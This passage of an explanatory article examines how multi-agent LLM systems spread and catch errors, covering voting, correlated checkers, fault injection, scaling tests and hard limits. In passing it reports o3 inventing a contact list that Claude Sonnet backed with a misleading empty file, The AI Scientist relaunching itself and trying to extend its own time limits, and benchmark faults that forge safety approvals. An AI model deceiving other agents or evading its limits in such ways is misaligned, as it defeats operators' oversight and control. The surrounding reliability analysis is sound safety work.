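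The transcripts suggest why the financial and planning tasks differ so much. A financial question divides naturally among agents, with one reading regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third assessing the effect on operations. A single agent can build a wall in Minecraft in three turns, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work. The team's messages used up computing that the agents needed for planning.

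Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, and this result held up best under their statistical checks. However, decentralised teams still gained a little on the workplace tasks, even though the single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them.

### Where the figure of 17.2 comes from

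The study is widely quoted for a different number, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This cannot mean that such teams fail 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even a team that failed every time would not double that rate.

The 17.2 is a *trace-level* amplification factor, which measures how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. They also define a *task-level* factor, the team's rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they list give even smaller values, shown in the last column.

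| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. Compared with a single agent, independent teams failed 1.9 times as often on the planning benchmark, while centralised teams failed 0.57 times as often on the financial one.

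Trace-level error amplification is highest in the independent teams, whose agents never communicate, so it can't be evidence that dense links spread errors. Nobody compares these agents' outputs, and each agent's mistakes go straight into the joint result. The decentralised teams, in which every agent can talk to every other, have less than half that amplification.

The 17.2 figure should be read cautiously even as a measure of missing checks. It is not a ratio of total work, since independent teams took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent. Trace-level amplification by itself also did not predict success in the researchers' regression (*p* = 0.66). That test was weak because the measure takes only five values, one per architecture, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from everything else that differs between architectures.

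A more direct comparison of factual errors shows the same pattern, with smaller differences. In architectures where agents checked one another's work, the factual error rate averaged 22.7% lower than for a single agent, and 31.4% lower on financial tasks, where numbers make checking easier. In independent teams it was 4.6% higher. But additional links also introduced new faults, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Kim and colleagues recorded rates of 1.8% for these faults in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

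### A second answer to the same question

None of these teams contained a deliberately introduced fault. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. In others they altered some of the lines or sentences in each of its messages, by default a fifth of them. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

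On average, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The systems ran on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the three types of system ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault.

The ranking seems to conflict with the message-fault experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which a flat layout coped far better than a hierarchical one, because the two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" for different arrangements. In one of the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, two agents debate the same question before a judge who reads both sides. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the supervisor received one worker's evidence by a single path, and the flat layout added a second. The more robust layout in both studies gave the last agent another route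 to the information it needed. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the hierarchical layout's robustness to a top agent that sees several versions of the same work.

A second worker protects against more faults than a second copy of one worker's evidence, because it can also help when the first worker was wrong. The comparison does not cleanly test this explanation, because it included only two systems of each type, with different prompts and numbers of agents. In the linear systems, the faulty agent also wrote the code, so its fault was bound to matter more.

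Some inserted faults even improved the result. In one run, an agent wrote a Fibonacci program with a mistake in it, and the researchers inserted a more obvious mistake just below. A second agent noticed the inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. But a team can correct an error only if one of its members notices a problem. When a comment beside a faulty line said the bug was fixed, all six systems accepted the code.

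Huang and colleagues then added two safeguards: instructions for every agent to challenge what it received, and an inspector agent that read and corrected all messages. In a linear team of programming agents, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when they rewrote one agent's instructions to introduce a fault. Adding both safeguards raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

That is an impressive result for one extra component and some instructions, but planted errors may be unusually easy to catch. The inspector did not have the altered instructions that produced the errors, and the same model without those instructions may well recognise them. If a model makes a mistake because it lacks some knowledge, an inspector running on that model probably lacks it too.

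### Voting through a million steps

Voting is a more systematic way to use spare components. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An ordinary computer program solves the puzzle easily, but the researchers wanted to know whether a chain of language-model calls could carry out that many steps without error.

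They gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model even in 2025. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system kept asking for answers until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The right answer then wins with probability

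1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*].

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. If *p* is 99.9%, a system without voting has practically no chance. With *k* = 2 the chance is 35%, and with *k* = 3 it is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, and the system made every move correctly. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a task much longer adds few votes per step.

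If *p* is below one half, the formula predicts that voting will lower accuracy. For a model that is right 40% of the time, a vote with *k* = 3 would pick the right answer only 23% of the time. The condition applies to each step separately, so a model can be right on 99.9% of steps overall and still fail the puzzle because it usually gets one particular position wrong.

For this reason, the researchers needed errors to fall on different steps each time. In a trial, they ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But at one error per thousand steps, each run would contain about ten errors, and finding no repeats among ten is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about a quarter. In the full run of a million steps, if errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. There were many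 more such steps when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. The trial was too small to reveal this dependence between errors.

As a remedy, the system discarded answers that were too long or did not follow the required format, and asked again. Accuracy dropped to around 90% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because a model that has gone wrong keeps repeating the same reasoning. The filtering barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

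Few real tasks meet all these conditions. Someone has to divide the work into tiny steps in advance, supply a correct strategy, and make sure two right answers look identical so the system can count them. A summary of a refund policy, for example, has many acceptable wordings. The experiment also assumes a correct starting position. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, every voter would have followed it.

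### Checkers that share a blind spot

Suppose three checkers examine each result, each misses 10% of errors, and any one of them can stop the result by objecting. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, and the rest are independent. All three miss the 5% of errors in the blind spot. Each misses about 5.3% of the remaining errors, and all three miss the same one about 0.015% of the time. In total, all three miss about 5% of errors, 50 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

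This is a common-cause failure, and adding checkers doesn't fix it. With ten, the joint miss rate is still 5%. Reducing the shared part from half of each checker's misses to a tenth lowers the joint miss rate for three checkers to about 1.1%, even though each still misses 10% by itself. Extra checkers also add false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound results, independently of the others, three together reject 27%.

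*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. Replacing weak checkers with strong ones may therefore reduce each checker's misses but increase the share of misses they have in common.

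In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

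Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

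*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Under the formula, adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose judges' errors stay positively correlated.

| | If judges erred independently | Actual panel |
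|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | about 94% | 72.0% |
| Error rate when all nine agreed | about 0.02% | 9.1% |

An operator who accepted unanimous verdicts without further checks would have let through about one error in eleven. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, as the average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

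These questions may be ambiguous, so the nine models could reasonably agree on a reading that most people did not choose. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is more clear-cut. The panel's error rate was 7.3%, compared with about 0.5% if the judges had been independent, and the nine judges provided only as much information as two independent ones.

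*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), which lists a bot as co-author, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Across 27,842 questions, the typical pair of models failed together far more often than chance, scoring 0.498 on a scale where zero means chance. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the typical correlation was −0.018. This suggests that most joint failures come from hard questions rather than a hidden flaw the models share.

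The two results differ mainly in how they measure difficulty. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, and this explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer scale. Zinner estimated it from the models' own answers. A question that nearly all models get wrong because of the same misconception then counts as hard, so adjusting for difficulty removes the joint failures that a panel's user would worry about. It makes little difference to that user whether nine judges fail together because the question is hard or because they learned the same mistake.

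Zinner also found that joint failures rose 4.3-fold when all the models received the same severely conflicting instructions, but milder shared errors mostly had no clear effect. The study is small and from a minor outlet, though it agrees with the larger experiments, in which an error in shared input did much more damage than an error at one agent.

Confidence does not reliably expose a shared error either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to show that they did so more often than chance.

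These findings explain why voting worked so well on the Towers of Hanoi even though every vote came from the same model. The model usually made the right move, and its occasional errors fell in different places each time. The panels of different models failed on questions that most of the models consistently got wrong. Before adding voters, a designer needs to know whether occasional or consistent errors are more common, and the number of companies that supplied the models is a poor guide.

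### When another component is worth adding

A checker that can change results may also spoil good ones, as some of the agents in *Hallucination Cascade* did. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong before the check, *c* the share of wrong results that the checker puts right, and *d* the share of right results that it spoils. Afterwards, the share of wrong results is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*.

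A checker reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than *d*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of results that are wrong before checking, *c* is the share of wrong results it corrects, and *d* is the share of right results it spoils. If it corrects half of all wrong results and spoils 2% of right ones, it helps only when more than about 3.8% of results are wrong to begin with.

| Wrong before the check | Wrong after the check |
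|---|---|
| 40% | 21.2% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 3.0% |

The same checker nearly halves a poor component's errors but increases a good component's errors by half. It breaks even when the component's error rate is about 3.8%. This may partly explain why teams helped less when a single agent was already successful, although Kim and colleagues put more weight on coordination overhead. A checker that worked with last year's model may therefore do harm with a better one, unless the checker has improved too.

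The information a checker uses matters as much as how carefully it works. The refund shop could add a second summariser from another company and pay only when both summaries give the same limit. If both read the old draft, they will agree on $5,000 and the check will miss the mistake. Asking the same summariser three times would catch a misread digit, but not a wrong limit that the draft states clearly.

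Looking up the limit in the shop's payment database would be a better addition, because the fault in the document files has not affected that database. The lookup adds a component and a link, but it makes the decision depend less on the summary. If the database has the correct limit and the lookup can block a payment, it would stop the $4,200 claim every time.

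## How should a robustness test be extrapolated to a larger system?

Most robustness test results do not carry over directly to a larger system. One exception is a lookup that blocks every payment above the limit, which works the same way whether the refund shop handles ten requests a day or ten thousand. To predict how a larger system will behave, a tester has to specify what will grow, put faults into the links between components, repeat the test at several sizes, and check the prediction against a size not used to make it. No small test will reveal some failures, so the designer also has to limit the damage they can do.

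### Say what will grow

The tester first states whether model size, the number of components or the number of steps will grow, then determines whether exposure to faults depends on their number or their share. For simple backdoors, exposure depended on the number, so the share that a small model tolerated was a poor guide to what larger models would tolerate.

Suppose the shop's files grow from 1,000 documents to 100,000 and still include one outdated draft policy. The share of wrong documents falls a hundredfold. But if the retriever fetches the five most relevant documents, it may fetch the draft as often as before, because few of the new documents concern refund limits. In a team of agents, the number of others each agent reads matters, not the size of the team.

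Protection may also fail to keep up as the system grows. In a pilot with 100 requests a day, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each. At 10,000 requests a day, the same care would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. It also suggests planting known errors among the items awaiting approval, then comparing how many the reviewers catch under normal load and when they have plenty of time. A large difference would suggest that the shop's pilot overstated the protection.

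None of this yields a failure rate, but it rules out some extrapolations before anyone runs a test.

### Put faults into the links

Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults at the connections between components, including handoffs between agents and boundaries with retrieval, memory, tools and outside services. The tester then measures whether the whole system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

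The list of links should include shared files. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that it contained the list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A tester who corrupted only the agents' messages would have missed this path. The false belief spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

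The test should use faults of several strengths. The shop could remove one qualification from a summary, then three, then all of them. If it tested only one strength, it couldn't tell whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly.

Each run with a fault also needs a matching run without one. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that records both kinds of run in the same format. It wraps an existing team of agents and inserts delays, lost messages or malformed responses at chosen links. They tried it on a two-agent demonstration and on ChatDev, a larger team of agents that designs, writes and tests software. In each run with a fault, they delayed either one model call or one message by one second. Their amplification factor is the extra running time divided by the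 one-second delay.

| System | What they delayed | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

A developer who measured the effect of delays in the demonstration and applied the result to ChatDev would have been wrong by a factor of about 46 for both kinds of delay. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that the delay cascades through ChatDev's many later steps. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the figure, because a one-second pause gives the agents no new information to act on. The comparison does not include pairs of runs without delays, which would have measured that variation.

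The time a step takes can vary widely for reasons other than the perturbation. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed replies between agents by about 15 seconds. Compared with clean runs, which had no added delay, the affected step took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more, because the work inside it also varied. A tester therefore needs several clean runs to measure how much they differ from one another.

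Fault injection of this kind measures what the chosen faults do in a system of the size tested, not how often they will occur in use or what they will do in a larger system.

### Predict a size before testing it

A tester who has results from several sizes can fit a trend and extend it. The best check is to predict the largest size from the others and compare the prediction with the actual result. Canale did this with the data on how much computation it takes to make spam classifiers resist attack. Canale registered the analysis code and decision rule before examining any outcomes, so neither could be adjusted later to make the trend look better. The 95% prediction interval from the smaller models contained the results of both training runs at the largest size. The trend's exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 whichever size was left out.

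This was a check against existing data, so it is weaker than a forecast of a new experiment. It also concerns the effort of correcting single models, without coupling. The method applies to coupled systems, but the exponents do not.

In Canale's own training experiment, a single run at the largest size was misleading. The experiment trained models not to agree with whatever view the prompt expressed. At 72 billion parameters, the one planned run needed far more examples than expected from the smaller models, which made the problem appear to grow sharply at that size. Canale then added two runs with different random seeds. Both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, within the predicted range, so the jump was specific to the first run.

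A trend can also fit every small size well and fail at larger ones. Canale proves that this happens whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose one kind of fault takes 100*n*^0.5 hours to correct and another takes *n*^1.5 hours, where *n* is size relative to the smallest system. The first kind takes most of the hours in small systems, but the second takes most of them in large ones.

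| Relative size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total, hours | 101 | 348 | 2,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Single power law fitted to sizes 1 and 10 | 101 | 348 | 1,198 | 14,200 |

The fitted law is already 40% too low at size 100, so a held-out test at that size would reveal the problem long before size 10,000, where the law is too low by a factor of 71. Extrapolation always underpredicts harm that is a sum of power laws, but it can overpredict if some faults level off or vanish in larger systems.

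Canale's measurements may show such a pattern. For false answers to questions that invite misconceptions, the exponent was −0.05 when fitted to all model sizes but 0.63 when fitted only to models with at least 7 billion parameters. The second figure comes from an exploratory analysis and has a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.19. Canale recommends reporting the slope between the two largest sizes alongside the overall fit.

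Estimating an exponent precisely takes more data than most tests collect. Canale calculates that five sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range, give a margin of ±0.1 on the exponent only if the results scatter by no more than about 11% around the trend. With seven sizes, the scatter can be as high as about 16%.

### Estimate the rates behind a threshold

Even a well-measured trend can stop holding at a threshold. In the ten-agent example, each round, an agent that relies on a false claim passes it to each reader with probability β = 0.05 and drops it with probability δ = 0.3. Suppose the shop plans a team of twelve agents that all read each other, and first tests teams of two, four and six. In each run, it plants a false claim in one agent and checks whether any agent still relies on it after 30 rounds.

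| Agents | Agents relying on the claim after one round, on average | Claims still alive after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 12, straight line through the results above | 1.25 | 3% |
| 12, threshold model | 1.25 | over 30% |

All three small teams look safe. The threshold model predicts that a team of twelve is not, because beyond seven agents a claim gains more believers per round than it loses. If the shop accepts up to 5% of claims surviving, a straight line through the last column would put the team of twelve within that limit.

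To avoid this mistake, a tester should extrapolate the growth factor in the middle column and then calculate the damage from it. The growth factor is the average after one round, 1 − δ + β(*n* − 1). It rises by exactly 0.05 with each extra agent, so a straight line through the column gives the correct value for twelve agents. The final damage curves upwards as agents are added because it depends on the growth factor compounded over many rounds.

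Testing several sizes also separates β from δ, which testing only four-agent systems cannot do. The slope across sizes gives β, and the level then gives δ.

In this example, 300 one-round runs at each of the three sizes would be enough to put the 95% interval for the twelve-agent prediction entirely above the threshold, at about 1.05 to 1.45. Confirming the prediction just past the threshold would be harder. The expected figure for a team of eight is 1.05, and distinguishing it from 1 would take roughly 800 runs.

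Once the shop knows β and δ, it can compare layouts by their ρ(*A*), which depends on who reads whom. A claim spreads if βρ(*A*) > δ.

| Layout for twelve agents | ρ(*A*) | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 11 | 1.25 |
| Two teams of six, with one agent in each reading one in the other | 5.2 | 0.96 |
| One hub that exchanges messages with eleven outer agents | 3.3 | 0.87 |
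| Each agent reads three others | 3 | 0.85 |

Only the first layout is above the threshold. But the growth factor describes later rounds, and a claim that starts at the hub can still mislead several outer agents at once.

The calculation assumes that β stays the same as the team grows. An agent reading eleven messages may give each less attention, which would lower β. It may also be more likely to accept a claim that several others repeat, as in the experiments where acceptance followed an S-shaped curve. The shop should therefore also plant the claim in two or three agents at once, and test a mid-sized team before the full one.

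A simpler method is to multiply the failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues, also from the Gradient Institute, suggest in their 2025 report. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This allows for a test that is somewhat too optimistic, but no customary factor is large enough for the jump in failures at a threshold. In the example, going from the 1.3% measured with six agents to the rate with twelve would take a factor of more than 20. If the simulation produced no failures, the estimate would remain zero whatever the factor.

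### Look for shared failures and report the worst cases

What a test without failures does provide is an upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p* and runs are independent, 300 runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail ten times in every thousand interactions. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The trials must also be independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and every task either always succeeds or always fails, only 30 trials are independent and the limit is 9.5%. The limit applies only to the size and conditions tested, so it doesn't bound the failure rate of a larger team that has crossed a threshold.

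When failures are rare, Reid and colleagues consider deliberately stressing the system more useful than repeating ordinary runs. If a fault would normally appear once in 10,000 requests, the tester can introduce it in every run. This measures the fault's effects, but the tester has to estimate its frequency from other evidence.

Shared failures need a separate test, because components with correlated errors give much less protection than the same number of independent ones. The tester gives every component the same planted errors and counts those that all of them miss. If two checkers each miss 10% of 300 errors, and their misses are independent, you would expect both to miss the same error about three times. Fifteen would point to a common weakness. Reid and colleagues propose such a test for fraud-detection agents and recommend including new kinds of fraud, since agents that disagree about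 familiar frauds may all miss an unfamiliar one. The test finds only the shared weaknesses that the planted errors trigger.

An average can hide the cases that matter most. In ChatDev, the mean amplification of a delayed message was nine times the median. A few very slow runs must have produced most of the total, so the mean describes neither a typical run nor a bad one. A more useful report would give the median, the 95th percentile and the worst run, along with the same three figures for runs without the fault. The tester should then repeat the worst cases with the same fault to see whether the fault or chance caused them.

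### What current tools measure

Two benchmarks from 2026 automate parts of this procedure. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, dated 2025 but released in 2026) tested single agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program interferes with the agents' tool calls according to one of three profiles.

| Profile | Tool calls affected | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow responses, empty responses |
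| Medium | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, stale data |
| Heavy | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats, cascading failures |

The experiments used only the medium one of the three graded fault profiles and a setting without faults, so they cannot show how performance changes as faults become more frequent. Running all three would not fully settle that question, because the mix of faults changes along with their frequency.

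Agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original requests and 88.1% with reworded ones, which included irrelevant details and corrections partway through. With rewording and faults together, the rate was 84.0%. Gupta states that ordinary success rates overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the overestimate here is about 15%.

Gupta also compared types of fault and found rate limits the most harmful. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with only rate limits and 98.75% with only timeouts, but with 80 runs of each, that is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance. Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, and each setting had only two runs per task. The benchmark measures how well one agent tolerates faulty tools, which is useful for extrapolation, but it doesn't include other agents or vary the system's size.

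AgentChaosBench, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, also covers links between agents. They ran five applications, each with three to five agents, and injected ten types of fault, including failed tools, misdirected tasks and bypassed safety checks. They paired each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. They then removed all traces of the injection from the records and asked five language models to name the fault and the component responsible.

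The best of these detectors, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right component first in 31% of cases, and the others did so in 20% to 27%. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing, and got both right in 22%.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of fault. All five detectors listed a failed tool among their top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases, because the record contains an error. None listed a bypassed safety check in more than one of 25. Three detectors also tried again with the clean run beside the faulty one. This raised one detector's success with oversized responses by 55 percentage points but did not help with bypassed checks, since a forged approval looks the same as a real one.

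The detectors had no special training for the task, and Zhang and colleagues did not test simple rules, which might easily catch a repeated call or a long delay. Still, a tester should not count on finding the faulty link after a large system has failed. Even with five agents or fewer, the median record was about 108,000 tokens long and the longest about 638,000. A tester who injects a fault knows where it went in, which is another reason to inject faults before deployment instead of waiting for them.

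### When nobody can test the full system

A full-scale test may cost too much or be too dangerous. A responsible shop would not, for example, plant a false refund limit in a live payment system to see how far it spreads. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that each starting point needs many runs because outcomes vary. Agents also adapt to one another, and their links may change during use. For these reasons, existing evaluations mostly rely on simplified simulations.

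A deeper objection is that tests below a threshold cannot show how a system behaves above it. The threshold model correctly predicted the result for twelve agents only because the example assumed that the model was true. No number of tests with six agents can prove that it holds with twelve.

Small tests can sometimes give a warning, because disturbances take longer to fade as a system approaches this kind of threshold. According to the threshold formula, agents in the example spend a combined total of about 4 rounds relying on one planted claim in a team of two, 7 in a team of four and 20 in a team of six. (The last figure is somewhat too high, because an agent that already holds the claim cannot adopt it again.) A shop that saw this pattern would have good reason to stop adding agents. But a small test gives no such warning of a failure whose cause is absent from the small system, such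 as competition for a budget that runs out only when many agents share it.

The practical answer to both objections is to keep the system within the tested range and extend that range in small steps. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes four stages: simple simulations, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If a result at one stage disagrees with earlier findings, the developer investigates before moving on. The 2026 report adds that testing should start with few agents and few permitted actions. For the refund shop, this means going from six agents to seven and then eight in isolation, with a written prediction each time, instead of going straight to twelve.

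Reid and colleagues warn that a pilot can hide coordination failures because people work more closely with the agents during it than they will later. In the threshold model, the reviewers raise δ. The shop should therefore reduce human review to its planned level before the pilot ends, while the number of requests is still small.

A system can grow without leaving the tested range if its teams stay largely isolated from each other. Two teams of six with a single link in each direction have a growth factor of 0.96, close to the 0.95 of one team alone. But if every agent also read one agent in the other team, the growth factor would be exactly 1.

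Limits on what a component can do work even when the prediction is wrong. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to control an agent's actions instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, much as a company requires approval for large expenses. They cite The AI Scientist, an agent that ran research experiments with little isolation. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and when experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit. An operator can cap processes, storage and running time from outside, where the agent cannot edit the caps, without foreseeing any of these actions. The 2026 report lists similar controls for teams, such as ceilings on the number of sub-agents and the rate of calls, automatic expiry, and a shutdown that also stops every agent the stopped agent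 has launched.

These limits make a system less useful, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict ones would cancel the benefit of using agents. The limits also need testing, because an operator relying on a cap that has silently failed is worse off than one who knows there is no cap. Many current systems, though, are small enough to test whole. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, and tightly controlled systems often had only one agent active at a time.

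With a limit, the shop can calculate its maximum loss instead of relying on an uncertain prediction. Suppose the payment system blocks any refund above $500 without a person's approval, and stops after 20 automatic refunds until someone has checked a sample. However the agents mislead one another, they can pay out at most $10,000 (20 × $500) before a person looks, provided both limits are enforced before the money leaves.
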